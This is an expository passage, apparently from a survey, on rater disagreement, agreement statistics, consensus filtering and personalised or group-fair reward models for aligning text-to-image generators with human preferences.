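Some dissenting votes are mistakes that the rater would take back after a second look. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, point to a Pick-a-Pic pair for a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. They consider one image obviously better in both quality and prompt match, but the rater chose the other. Even this vote may not be a mistake, because Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for their own prompts, and this user may have wanted something that the prompt didn't mention.

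Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. On average, people gave higher scores for harm to others. If the form had asked only "Is this image harmful?", two people with the same opinion of an image could have given different answers because one was rating harm to themselves and the other harm to others.

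Two raters can agree about every quality of an image and still choose differently because they weigh the qualities differently. Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle against a blue door. Both raters give a plain but accurate picture 9 for matching the prompt and 5 for beauty, and they give a gorgeous picture with a green door 6 and 9. A rater who puts 70 per cent of the weight on matching the prompt and the rest on beauty prefers the accurate picture, 7.8 to 6.9, while a rater who reverses those weights prefers the other, 8.1 to 6.2.

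Finally, people have different tastes and values. Some find a glossy portrait beautiful and others find it fake. One of the prompts that Rastogi and colleagues used was "muslim drinking", and two people can agree on what such an image shows but disagree about whether it is harmful.

It is often hard to tell which of these sources caused a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and 18 preferred one image while 7 preferred the other. The researchers attribute the split to subjective taste. But they had asked people to consider both beauty and the match with the prompt, and people weighting these two criteria differently would explain the split equally well. The prompt also leaves open whether the girl should still look like a cat.

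### What further ratings can tell apart

Asking more people gives a more exact split but not its cause. If a share p of people prefer image A and raters press the wrong button with probability ε, the share of votes for A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

A 60–40 vote between two images could come from a population whose preferences are split 60–40 and who make no mistakes when voting, or from one that is split 70–30 and votes for the wrong image by mistake a quarter of the time.

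Asking the same rater again helps separate mistakes from preferences, because a rater will usually repeat a settled preference but is unlikely to repeat a random slip. But someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, and the error will look like a preference. A changed answer is also ambiguous, since the rater may have made a mistake or changed their mind.

Rating each quality separately can show why raters disagree. If they agree that image A matches the prompt better and image B is prettier, but disagree about which is better overall, they are weighing the two qualities differently. If they disagree about which image is prettier, they have different tastes or understand "prettier" differently.

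This works only if raters can judge the qualities separately, and some can't. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organisations, each of which appointed a community lead to judge generated images of its members. In early trials, the leads couldn't rate representation consistently when image quality was poor. They also struggled to compare pairs of images, for example when one portrayed a disabled person as childlike and the other left out the disability. The researchers settled on a single overall score from 1 to 5.

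Kraus and Kroll (2025), writing about text labelling in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to find out whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreements. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake, citing a study of television violence in which agreement was high because detailed rules had replaced the raters' own idea of violence. Those rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

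### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance. If two people each call 90 per cent of images safe without looking at them, they agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agreed on 85 per cent of images but would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance, kappa would be only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups in which everyone rates every item. Kraus and Kroll recommend a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when different people rate different items.

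Researchers have reported agreement on images in several ways, so the figures below can't be ranked against one another.

| Dataset | Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2, test set | 10 annotators ranked each group of 9 or 10 images | Percentage agreement | 61.6 to 93.1%, depending on the generators |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators compared each pair | "Convergence" | 76.5% on average |
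| DIVE | 20 to 30 people rated each image for harm | Inter-rater reliability, corrected for chance | 0.24 |
| Community ratings | One person rated some images twice | Weighted kappa | 0.54 |

As mentioned earlier for HPD v2, annotators agreed less often when comparing generators of similar quality, and this held across the generators that Wu and colleagues compared. Annotators agreed 84 to 93 per cent of the time when Stable Diffusion 2.0 faced one of five weaker generators, but only 65 to 66 per cent when it faced Stable Diffusion 1.4, CogView2, DALL·E 2 or a real photograph. Only one annotator ranked each group in the training set, so nobody can tell which of those comparisons other people would have disputed.

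Kappa for these figures depends on what counts as chance. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, as with coin tosses, 93.1 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.86. But if every annotator favoured Stable Diffusion 2.0 over GLIDE 96.4 per cent of the time, whatever the two images looked like, they would still agree on 93.1 per cent of pairs, and kappa against that baseline would be zero. High agreement between unequal generators is therefore weak evidence that people share a taste in the finer qualities of an image.

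Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5 per cent for HPDv3, against 59.9 per cent for HPD v2, and conclude that their annotations are more reliable. They don't give a formula for convergence, and it can't be the same as Wu and colleagues' percentage agreement, because 59.9 is lower than the agreement Wu and colleagues report for any pair of generators. HPDv3 also pairs images from generators of very different strength, from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.1-dev, so easier comparisons may explain part of the difference.

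The low agreement figure for DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues' dataset, is partly due to how they chose the images. They started with images that someone had submitted as unsafe and favoured those on which the submitter and five trained safety raters were most evenly split. Raters would probably agree more often on a random sample of images.

### How far one person agrees with themselves

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one of the community leads rated a subset of images again after six months. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a change from 5 to 1 counts 16 times as much as a change from 5 to 4. A value of 0.54 means the average penalty was 46 per cent of what chance would produce.

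Most scores that changed moved by only one point. The researchers looked at examples and found that the lead had often become stricter after noticing a blindfold, an implausible guide dog or a cane in the wrong setting. They interpret the changes as better judgement rather than random noise. Either way, the lead disagreed with their own earlier scores in these cases.

This limits how well any model can predict such ratings. For each community, the researchers generated images from 100 prompts with three generators, collected the lead's ratings and trained a vision-language model on them. On new prompts, the model's weighted kappa with community ratings was 0.46 for a Kenyan organisation of people of short stature, 0.44 for a US organisation of people with dwarfism, and 0.24 for a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments. Two scorers without community-specific training had kappas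 near zero. The two highest values aren't far below the lead's agreement with themselves, although that self-agreement was measured on different images.

### What training does with a split vote

As in the earlier bicycle example, a 60–40 vote for image A over image B becomes a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When the reference model makes both images equally often, the optimal generator produces them in the ratio

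A : B = exp(ln 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

The table shows how quickly this ratio grows as β falls, for this vote and two others.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 60–40 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 3,300 |
| 75–25 | 3 | 243 | 3.5 billion |

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If everyone prefers A and the 40 votes for B were mistakes, dropping B is correct. But if 40 per cent of people really prefer B, the generator will almost never give them B.

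Even then, whether a generator should match the split in votes depends on how many images each person sees. If 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, a generator that always makes A gives 60 per cent of people the image they prefer. One that makes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent does so for only 52 per cent when each person sees a single image. The mixed generator does better when people see several images, as in the earlier comparison of varied and collapsed generators.

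It also matters whether the same people are outvoted each time. If the minority changes from pair to pair, the majority agrees with everyone most of the time, but if the same people are always outvoted, the generator consistently serves them badly. A score that pools all the votes is the same in both cases.

### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

HPSv3 is the clearest example of training on consensus. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. In the main dataset, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs for which the annotators reached a confidence above 95 per cent.

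A pair's confidence can differ from its share of votes. In one example, eight of nine annotators (89 per cent) chose the same image, and the confidence was 0.98. Elsewhere the paper gives the required level of agreement as 90 per cent.

The case for this procedure is that individual votes contain many careless mistakes. For two pairs that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, the fastest votes took 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and compare two images. Someone guessing would pass the entry test only 0.6 per cent of the time. A reward model also can't learn much from a label that would probably change if another person voted.

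The results are compatible with this argument. HPSv3 predicted 72.8 per cent of choices on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while the same network trained only on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6 per cent. But HPSv3's training set was also larger and more varied. To measure the effect of the filter, researchers would need to train one model on filtered pairs and another on an equal number of unfiltered pairs from the same source.

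The objection to this procedure is that it also removes people and pairs for reasons of taste. An applicant who agrees with the artists on 90 per cent of pairs passes the entry test 96 per cent of the time, but one who agrees on 70 per cent passes only 24 per cent of the time, however careful they are. For HPD v2, by contrast, Wu and colleagues could hire an applicant with a low test score who gave good reasons for their choices. This is slower, but it lets the developer distinguish unusual taste from carelessness.

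The filter on pairs has a similar effect. Suppose it keeps a pair only when at least eight of nine annotators agree. It keeps 77 per cent of the pairs on which 90 per cent of people prefer the same image, but only 7 per cent of those on which 60 per cent do. The few 60–40 pairs that survive look almost unanimous by chance, and their labels favour the majority's image about 19 times as often as the other. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on these pairs would learn a score difference of 2.9 instead of 0.41. For these pairs, the filter suppresses the minority's choice as much as dividing β by seven would.

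The filter may also remove far more genuine differences in preference than mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite a study of two preference datasets for language models in which more than 30 per cent of examples contained disagreement. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should value variety in human judgements for its own sake and release each annotator's votes. The proportion may differ for images, where quick visual choices could produce more mistakes.

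HPSv3's training data still contained many contested choices. About 652,000 of its 1.52 million training pairs passed the confidence filter. Another 250,000 came from HPD v2 and were chosen with the help of a model trained on a hand-picked set. The rest came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and Midjourney users.

Both sides could accept a compromise in which the developer uses the filter for visible faults, such as a third wheel on a bicycle, and the full vote for style. Someone would still have to sort the pairs into these two groups, which often overlap. For example, a distorted face may be a fault in a passport photo but a stylistic choice in an expressionist portrait.

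### Differences between groups of raters

If groups of raters differ systematically, the same people are more likely to be outvoted repeatedly. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether groups differ in the harm they perceive in images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs for sexual content, violence or bias.

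When people rated how harmful an image was to themselves, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for people aged 18 to 27 compared with those aged 44 and over. When people rated harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. All these differences were statistically significant, but they are so small that knowing someone's gender or age would barely help to predict their rating.

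The researchers also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43 and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Only these three ratios remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups tested. Overall reliability was 0.24, so much of the disagreement must lie within groups.

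Small average differences can still change decisions. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set of scores to label images safe or unsafe. When the group was South Asian, Latinx or Black raters, each group would probably call 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (5 or 6 per cent) unsafe while the others would call them safe. A developer who hires few people from these groups would probably miss such images, even if several raters voted on each one.

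These results are about judgments of harm on images chosen for being contested, so they don't show whether the same groups differ about which of two harmless pictures is more attractive. Raters can also be grouped by things other than demographics. Artists and casual users, for example, may differ more in taste than men and women do.

### Training that allows for doubtful labels

A developer can keep contested pairs but have the training method give them less weight. Ma and colleagues did this for HPSv3 by having the reward model predict a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score. The model then averages over both score distributions to calculate the probability that people prefer one image to the other. If the means differ by 2 and the scores are certain, the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that people choose the higher-scoring image. If each score has a standard deviation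 of 2, the prediction falls to about 73 per cent.

Compared with the ordinary loss, this raised accuracy from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic and by less than one percentage point on three other datasets. It lets the model be less sure about an image, but doesn't let it represent two groups with opposite preferences.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive-DPO, looks for doubtful labels while it trains the generator. It compares the current generator with averaged copies of earlier versions, using each one's implicit reward to predict which image the rater chose. For every pair it calculates

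u = c · s, and weight = 1 / (1 + k·u)

Here c is high when the versions predict the opposite of the rater's choice, and s is the variance of their reward margins. The weight multiplies the pair's loss. With k = 10, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with u = 0.1 counts half as much as one with u = 0. The method also requires a larger margin on pairs it treats as reliable, but this added little benefit.

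To test it, the researchers randomly reversed some of Pick-a-Pic's labels and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. The table gives ImageReward scores. The score before training was −0.15.

| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Reversing 30 per cent of the labels lowered Diffusion-DPO's score by 0.21 points and Adaptive-DPO's by 0.12, so the new method is more robust to random errors. But it already had most of its advantage before any labels were reversed. That could mean Pick-a-Pic already contains many doubtful labels, or that the weighting improves training in some other way.

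On the original labels, Adaptive-DPO also beat two simpler remedies. Robust-DPO, which needs an estimate of the error rate, scored 0.20. Replacing each label with the majority of the human vote and four automatic scores gave 0.32. The differences were smaller on SDXL, where Adaptive-DPO scored 0.95, Robust-DPO 0.93 and Diffusion-DPO 0.87.

One weakness of the formula is that the product of c and s is small when either factor is small. If every version of the generator strongly and consistently contradicts a label, c is high but s may be close to zero, in which case the pair keeps nearly its full weight, even though such labels are among the most likely to be mistakes.

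A more serious objection is that the method reduces the weight of minority tastes as well as mistakes, even though Zhang and colleagues clearly distinguish the two. Randomly reversing labels imitates only the mistakes, and they partly acknowledge this when they note that real minority labels follow other patterns. They also measured success entirely with automatic scores, most of them trained on pooled human judgements. A generator that failed to reflect unusual tastes would probably still do well on such scores, so they can't show what the minority lost.

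Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user codes would allow a better test. Mistaken votes should be scattered across users, apart from a few careless users, and shouldn't follow any pattern in the images. If the low-weight votes came mainly from people who repeatedly chose the same kind of image, the method would be suppressing their taste. Researchers could then show these people images from both generators and ask which they prefer.

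## Aligning with individuals and groups

A developer who doesn't want to combine everyone's votes into one score has three main alternatives:

- A personal reward, r_u(c, x), depends on the user u as well as the prompt c and the image x. It assumes that each person has fairly stable tastes, which show in their past choices.
- A group reward, r_g(c, x), is the same for every member of a group g. It assumes that members have similar tastes, either because they share a background or because a program grouped people who vote alike.
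- User-set trade-offs combine several general rewards, such as beauty and match with the prompt, using weights that the user chooses: w₁ · r₁(c, x) + w₂ · r₂(c, x). The user must know what they want, and the developer's rewards must cover it.

Training a separate generator for every user would take a lot of compute, so researchers look for something that takes less to change, such as the prompt, the starting noise or the mix of a few trained models.

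### PAMELA: ratings from 200 people

Most preference datasets have only one or two votes per image, too few to compare one person's taste with another's. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) present a denser dataset, PAMELA, in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They generated 5,077 artistic and photographic images with FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana, and collected about 70,000 ratings from about 200 people. Around 15 people rated each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", according to how beautiful they found it and how much they liked it.

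The team then trained a model to predict how a particular user would rate an image. Its inputs are the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, and a description of the user, including age and gender. It also learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that captures tastes the user's description doesn't explain.

A new user has no embedding, so the program estimates one from 15 images they have rated. It averages the embeddings of those images, giving more weight to higher ratings, then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and blends their user embeddings. Low-rated images still count towards the average, so the average depends partly on which images the person happened to see.

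The table shows pairwise accuracy for 27 new users. The last column compares each model with the average rating instead of individual ratings.

| Scoring model | Individual ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Q-Align (aesthetics) | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| ImageReward | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| PAMELA predictor | 66.3 | 68.0 |

The lead over HPSv3 is only 2 points, and it may not come from personalisation. Unlike HPSv3, the predictor was trained on ratings of images from the same two generators. Maerten and colleagues also report that 15 images and five neighbours gave the best results on this test set. Other settings scored between 63.7 and 66.2 per cent, sometimes below HPSv3.

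In a further test, averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets, removing the user embedding raised accuracy for new users from 70.6 to 71.9 per cent but lowered it for people in the training set from 73.1 to 71.2 per cent. The embedding therefore improves accuracy for people in the training set, but estimating it from 15 images reduces accuracy for new users.

When raters disagreed about a pair, the predictor was right 61.4 per cent of the time for known users and 55.2 per cent for new ones. Maerten and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, and argue that a general score would do no better than chance. But if ten people prefer one image and five the other, a general score that ranks the majority's choice higher is right for two thirds of them. They don't report HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs, which is needed for the comparison.

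### Steering by rewriting the prompt

To personalise an image, a language model writes 20 versions of the prompt, FLUX.2 [dev] makes an image from each, and the predictor scores the images for the user. The best prompt becomes the starting point for the next round. The process runs for at most five rounds, so a single request can require up to 100 images.

Six people from the training set then made 7,650 blind comparisons between images for 18 prompts. Maerten and colleagues converted the choices to an Elo scale.

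| How the prompt was optimised | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| For the person judging | 1065 |
| For one of the other five people | 1038 |
| Not at all | 1016 |
| For HPSv3 | 959 |
| For Q-Align | 922 |

Personalised images led unoptimised ones by 49 points, which means people would choose them about 57 per cent of the time. Images optimised for somebody else led the unoptimised ones by 22 points, so nearly half the gain came from general improvement. A person's own version would beat those images about 54 per cent of the time. Personalisation therefore had a small benefit, and the people it was tested on had probably rated hundreds of images each.

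The ratings also provide human evidence of reward hacking. People liked images optimised for HPSv3 less than unoptimised ones, and the optimised images were generic and oversaturated.

### PAT: a personal reward from a few comparisons

PAT, the method in *Personalize at Test Time*, learns from a user's choices between pairs of images. Most of the work happens once, for all users:

- A vision-language model checks 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood.
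- An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduces the 512 yes-or-no answers to 50 numbers.
- Another network, the evaluator, learns to give any prompt and image 50 scores. Its training ties each score to one of the 50 numbers and also favours the images that people chose.

Each user then needs only 50 weights, λ_u. The personal reward is the weighted sum of the scores s(c, x), and the Bradley–Terry model gives

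P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(λ_u · [s(c, A) − s(c, B)])

Suppose there are only two scores, for colour and detail, and A is 1 point ahead on colour and 1 point behind on detail. A user with weights of 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for detail chooses A 73 per cent of the time. A user with the weights reversed chooses A 27 per cent of the time, so the same evaluator can represent opposite tastes.

PAT splits each user's weights into a part G that all users share and a personal part b_u, and penalises large values of b_u. The weights of a user with few recorded choices therefore stay close to the average. Training alternates between fitting the users' weights and improving the evaluator.

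The researchers tested this on 631 active Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 choices from each. PAT predicted 77.1 per cent of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5 per cent when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, including the 66 people with only 11 to 20 training comparisons. Of the 631 users, 390 had more than 60.

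These figures may be too high for new prompts. Pick-a-Pic's app replaced only the rejected image, so consecutive pairs often share a prompt and an image. If one pair is in the training set and the next in the test set, the reward can score well by learning that the user liked that particular image. The paper doesn't mention keeping such pairs in the same set.

PAT generates images with a deterministic sampler, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the result. It makes an image, scores it with the personal reward, and sends the gradient back through all the denoising steps to adjust the noise. It repeats this 30 times while the generator's weights stay frozen. The method needs no separate model for each user, but every image takes about 30 times as much generation, plus the computation for the gradients.

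With Stable Diffusion 3.5, PAT's images beat the ordinary ones in 63.0 per cent of comparisons. A method that fine-tunes the generator to respond to user profiles won 58.5 per cent, and adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons after writing its own profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices. The users never saw the images, so the result shows only that the images fit GPT-5.5's profiles of their tastes. The ordinary images scored slightly higher on PickScore and the aesthetic score, so the gain doesn't seem to come from better general quality.

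### Letting users set the trade-off

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, let the user choose the weights directly. They fine-tune one copy of the generator for each reward, with the same KL penalty. At each denoising step, every copy proposes a direction f in which to move the noisy image, and the sampler follows their weighted average:

f_w ≈ w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂

The ideal correction to the reference model's direction is the gradient of log E[exp(r/β)], where E averages over all the finished images that the noisy one could become. These corrections don't add up across rewards, so Cheng and colleagues approximate the expression with E[r/β], whose gradients do add up. The error is small when the noisy image already largely determines the reward, and can grow when β is small.

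The user can also adjust the KL penalty after training. As in preference-guided diffusion, the sampler scales the difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' directions. Doubling that difference approximates training with half the penalty.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with equal weights on ImageReward and VILA, a score for beauty.

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
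|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| One model trained for these weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Averaging the two models' parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one model per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |

Diffusion Blend matched the specially trained model's average of 0.24. It did slightly worse than that model when the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, in either order. The faster version picks one of the two models at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights, so it takes almost no extra time.

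These scores come from the same rewards the models trained on, and no users took part. A bigger limitation is that the user can choose only among the qualities the developer has provided. Two people who both care about beauty but disagree about what is beautiful would set the same weights and get the same images.

### A deployed system at Alibaba

Alibaba uses personalised generation to design clothes. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) describes a service in which a merchant types a description and selects the images they like from several options. The merchant can sell an item from its picture and manufacture it only after enough orders arrive.

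Lin and colleagues call their method "group-level" personalisation, but the groups are sets of candidate images, not groups of people. The reward depends on a merchant's profile, with features such as product style and price level, so two merchants with identical profiles get the same scores. An added network feeds the profile into the generator. The training loss extends DPO by comparing each selected image with all the rejected ones at once:

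P(A beats all rejected images) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + Σ exp(r(rejected))]

With three rejected images and equal scores, this probability is 25 per cent. In one example, two merchants entered the same description of a dress. One got a minimalist design with bell sleeves and the other a luxurious one with sequins, matching their earlier choices.

Shoppers clicked on the AI-generated items 17.8 per cent more often in search and 13.4 per cent more often in recommendations than on human-designed items in the same store. The conversion rate, which measures how often interest leads to a purchase, was 17.3 per cent higher. All three figures are relative increases.

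Lin and colleagues didn't compare sales of personalised and unpersonalised AI designs, so their gains don't show that personalisation worked. They attribute the gains to more attractive digital fashion models and to design cycles that shrank from months to days. The clicks also came from shoppers, whereas the system learned merchants' tastes. In a blind test, eight fashion experts rated the AI-generated images slightly below the human-designed ones (1.67 versus 1.77 out of 2).

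### Averaging or helping the worst-off group

If a model adapts its images to each user, no user's preferences have to give way to the majority's. But the developer still needs a default for new users and for images that many people will see, and must decide how much weight to give different groups' preferences.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Their work is on language models, but the rule applies to any generator p:

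maximise over p: [the smallest expected r_g among the groups] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the labels, alternating between estimating which group each person's votes fit and refitting each group's reward. They also prove that a single reward must fall short for some groups. A pooled reward learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size, so it fits a group less well when the group is smaller and its preferences are more distinctive. In one experiment, most labels favoured positive film reviews and a minority favoured short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length.

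The two rules can lead to different generators. Suppose that 80 per cent of users want photographs and 20 per cent want drawings, and that each group gets a reward of 1 from its own style and 0 from the other. If a is the share of images that are photographs, the average reward is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). Without a KL penalty, this is highest at a = 1, so averaging leads to a generator that makes only photographs. The worst-off group's reward is the smaller of a and 1 − a, which is highest at a = 0.5. Under the max-min rule, each group therefore gets the style it wants half the time, and the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

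The max-min rule prevents a minority from getting nothing, but it does not account for group size. It would split the images equally even if only 1 per cent of users wanted drawings. It would also rank a generator that gives two groups rewards of 5.1 each above one that gives them 9 and 5.

The rule also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, which votes alone can't provide. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged but can stop the group from being ranked worst-off. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model removes such shifts, but not differences in scale. A group whose members often vote carelessly will have smaller score differences, so it will seem to gain less from the same improvement.

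*MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method for language models, notes that competing objectives make max-min training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

### Who defines the groups?

The result of the max-min rule can depend on how the developer groups users. In the example above, suppose the developer divides users by age instead of taste, and 80 per cent of both young and old users want photographs. Each age group's average reward is then highest when the generator makes only photographs, so the max-min rule selects that generator and the users who want drawings get none.

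Demographic groups may be a poor substitute for groups based on taste. Removing the demographic description from the PAMELA predictor lowered its accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points. When Maerten and colleagues optimised prompts for different age groups, the images for younger people were more saturated, but the evidence is a set of sample images. Inferring groups from votes avoids relying on demographics, but someone still has to choose the number of groups, and a small minority can be merged into a larger group.

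A community can instead define what makes an image good. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes LIVS, a dataset for which a community set the criteria. The project used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL with DPO. Raters judged each pair of images on several criteria and could answer "neutral". But DPO needs one preferred image per pair, so the project had to reduce those judgements to a single label. The trade-off between the community's criteria therefore depended on how the project combined the judgements.

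### Are personal rewards easier to exploit?

A personal reward is learned from far fewer labels than a general one. With 20 comparisons and 50 weights, a program can nearly always find weights that fit every choice, even if the user chose at random. PAT's shared weights and its penalty on personal differences must therefore provide much of the information missing from the comparisons.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate weights. In a test with simulated users, one user's true weights were 0.11 for the aesthetic score and 0.22 for PickScore. From 100 choices, PAT estimated them as 0 and 0.44 on average, yet it predicted about 89 per cent of new choices. Strongly optimising a generator for this reward would give too much weight to PickScore and none to the aesthetic score.

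Optimisation needs a limit whether the reward is personal or general. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that unlimited optimisation collapses onto the highest-scoring image, which makes reward hacking inevitable for any reward. PAT does not penalise changes to the noise, but its 30 small steps limit them to about 0.15 standard deviations in total for each noise value.

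However, a personal reward with 50 weights on shared scores can go wrong in fewer ways than a large network. More labels don't guarantee that a reward is safe to optimise. HPSv3 learned from over a million comparisons, but in the PAMELA study, optimising prompts for it made images worse, while optimising them for personal predictions made images better. Users can also reject a bad image immediately, which gives the program a new label where its reward was wrong.

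The PAMELA result covers only people who gave many ratings and a fairly gentle form of optimisation. A direct test would be to fit separate rewards to 15, 50 and 300 ratings from the same person, optimise against each one equally hard, and have that person judge the resulting images.

### Harm and the depiction of people

Even a perfect personal reward would reflect only what one user likes, so if that user enjoys pictures that demean some group, the reward would favour those pictures. *Personalize at Test Time* acknowledges that personalisation can reinforce biased preferences, and that a record of someone's choices can reveal sensitive information.

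Rastogi and colleagues argue that image models should be steerable towards diverse and often conflicting values. Steering works well for style, and perhaps for deciding which upsetting images a person wants to avoid. It works less well when an image also affects other people, including those it depicts. For example, the community leads who rated images of disabled people were judging a question that another user's taste can't settle.

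A developer could let personal rewards control style and use shared checks for harm. The veto that Ban and colleagues used against garbled text would suit this, because a high personal score can't offset a failed check. People would still have to reconcile their different views on the checks, but on a much smaller set of questions.

Some harms appear only across many images, as when a generator makes every doctor male. *PopAlign* (2024) addresses this by applying DPO to sets of images. A developer might label a set with equal numbers of male and female doctors as preferred to a set with only men. The implicit reward of a set is the sum of its images' implicit rewards. Male doctors appear in both sets, but more often in the rejected one, so on balance training makes them less common and female doctors more common. The developer still has to decide which mix to prefer, such as equal numbers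 or the proportions in the profession, because this can't be inferred from a user's preferences about single images.
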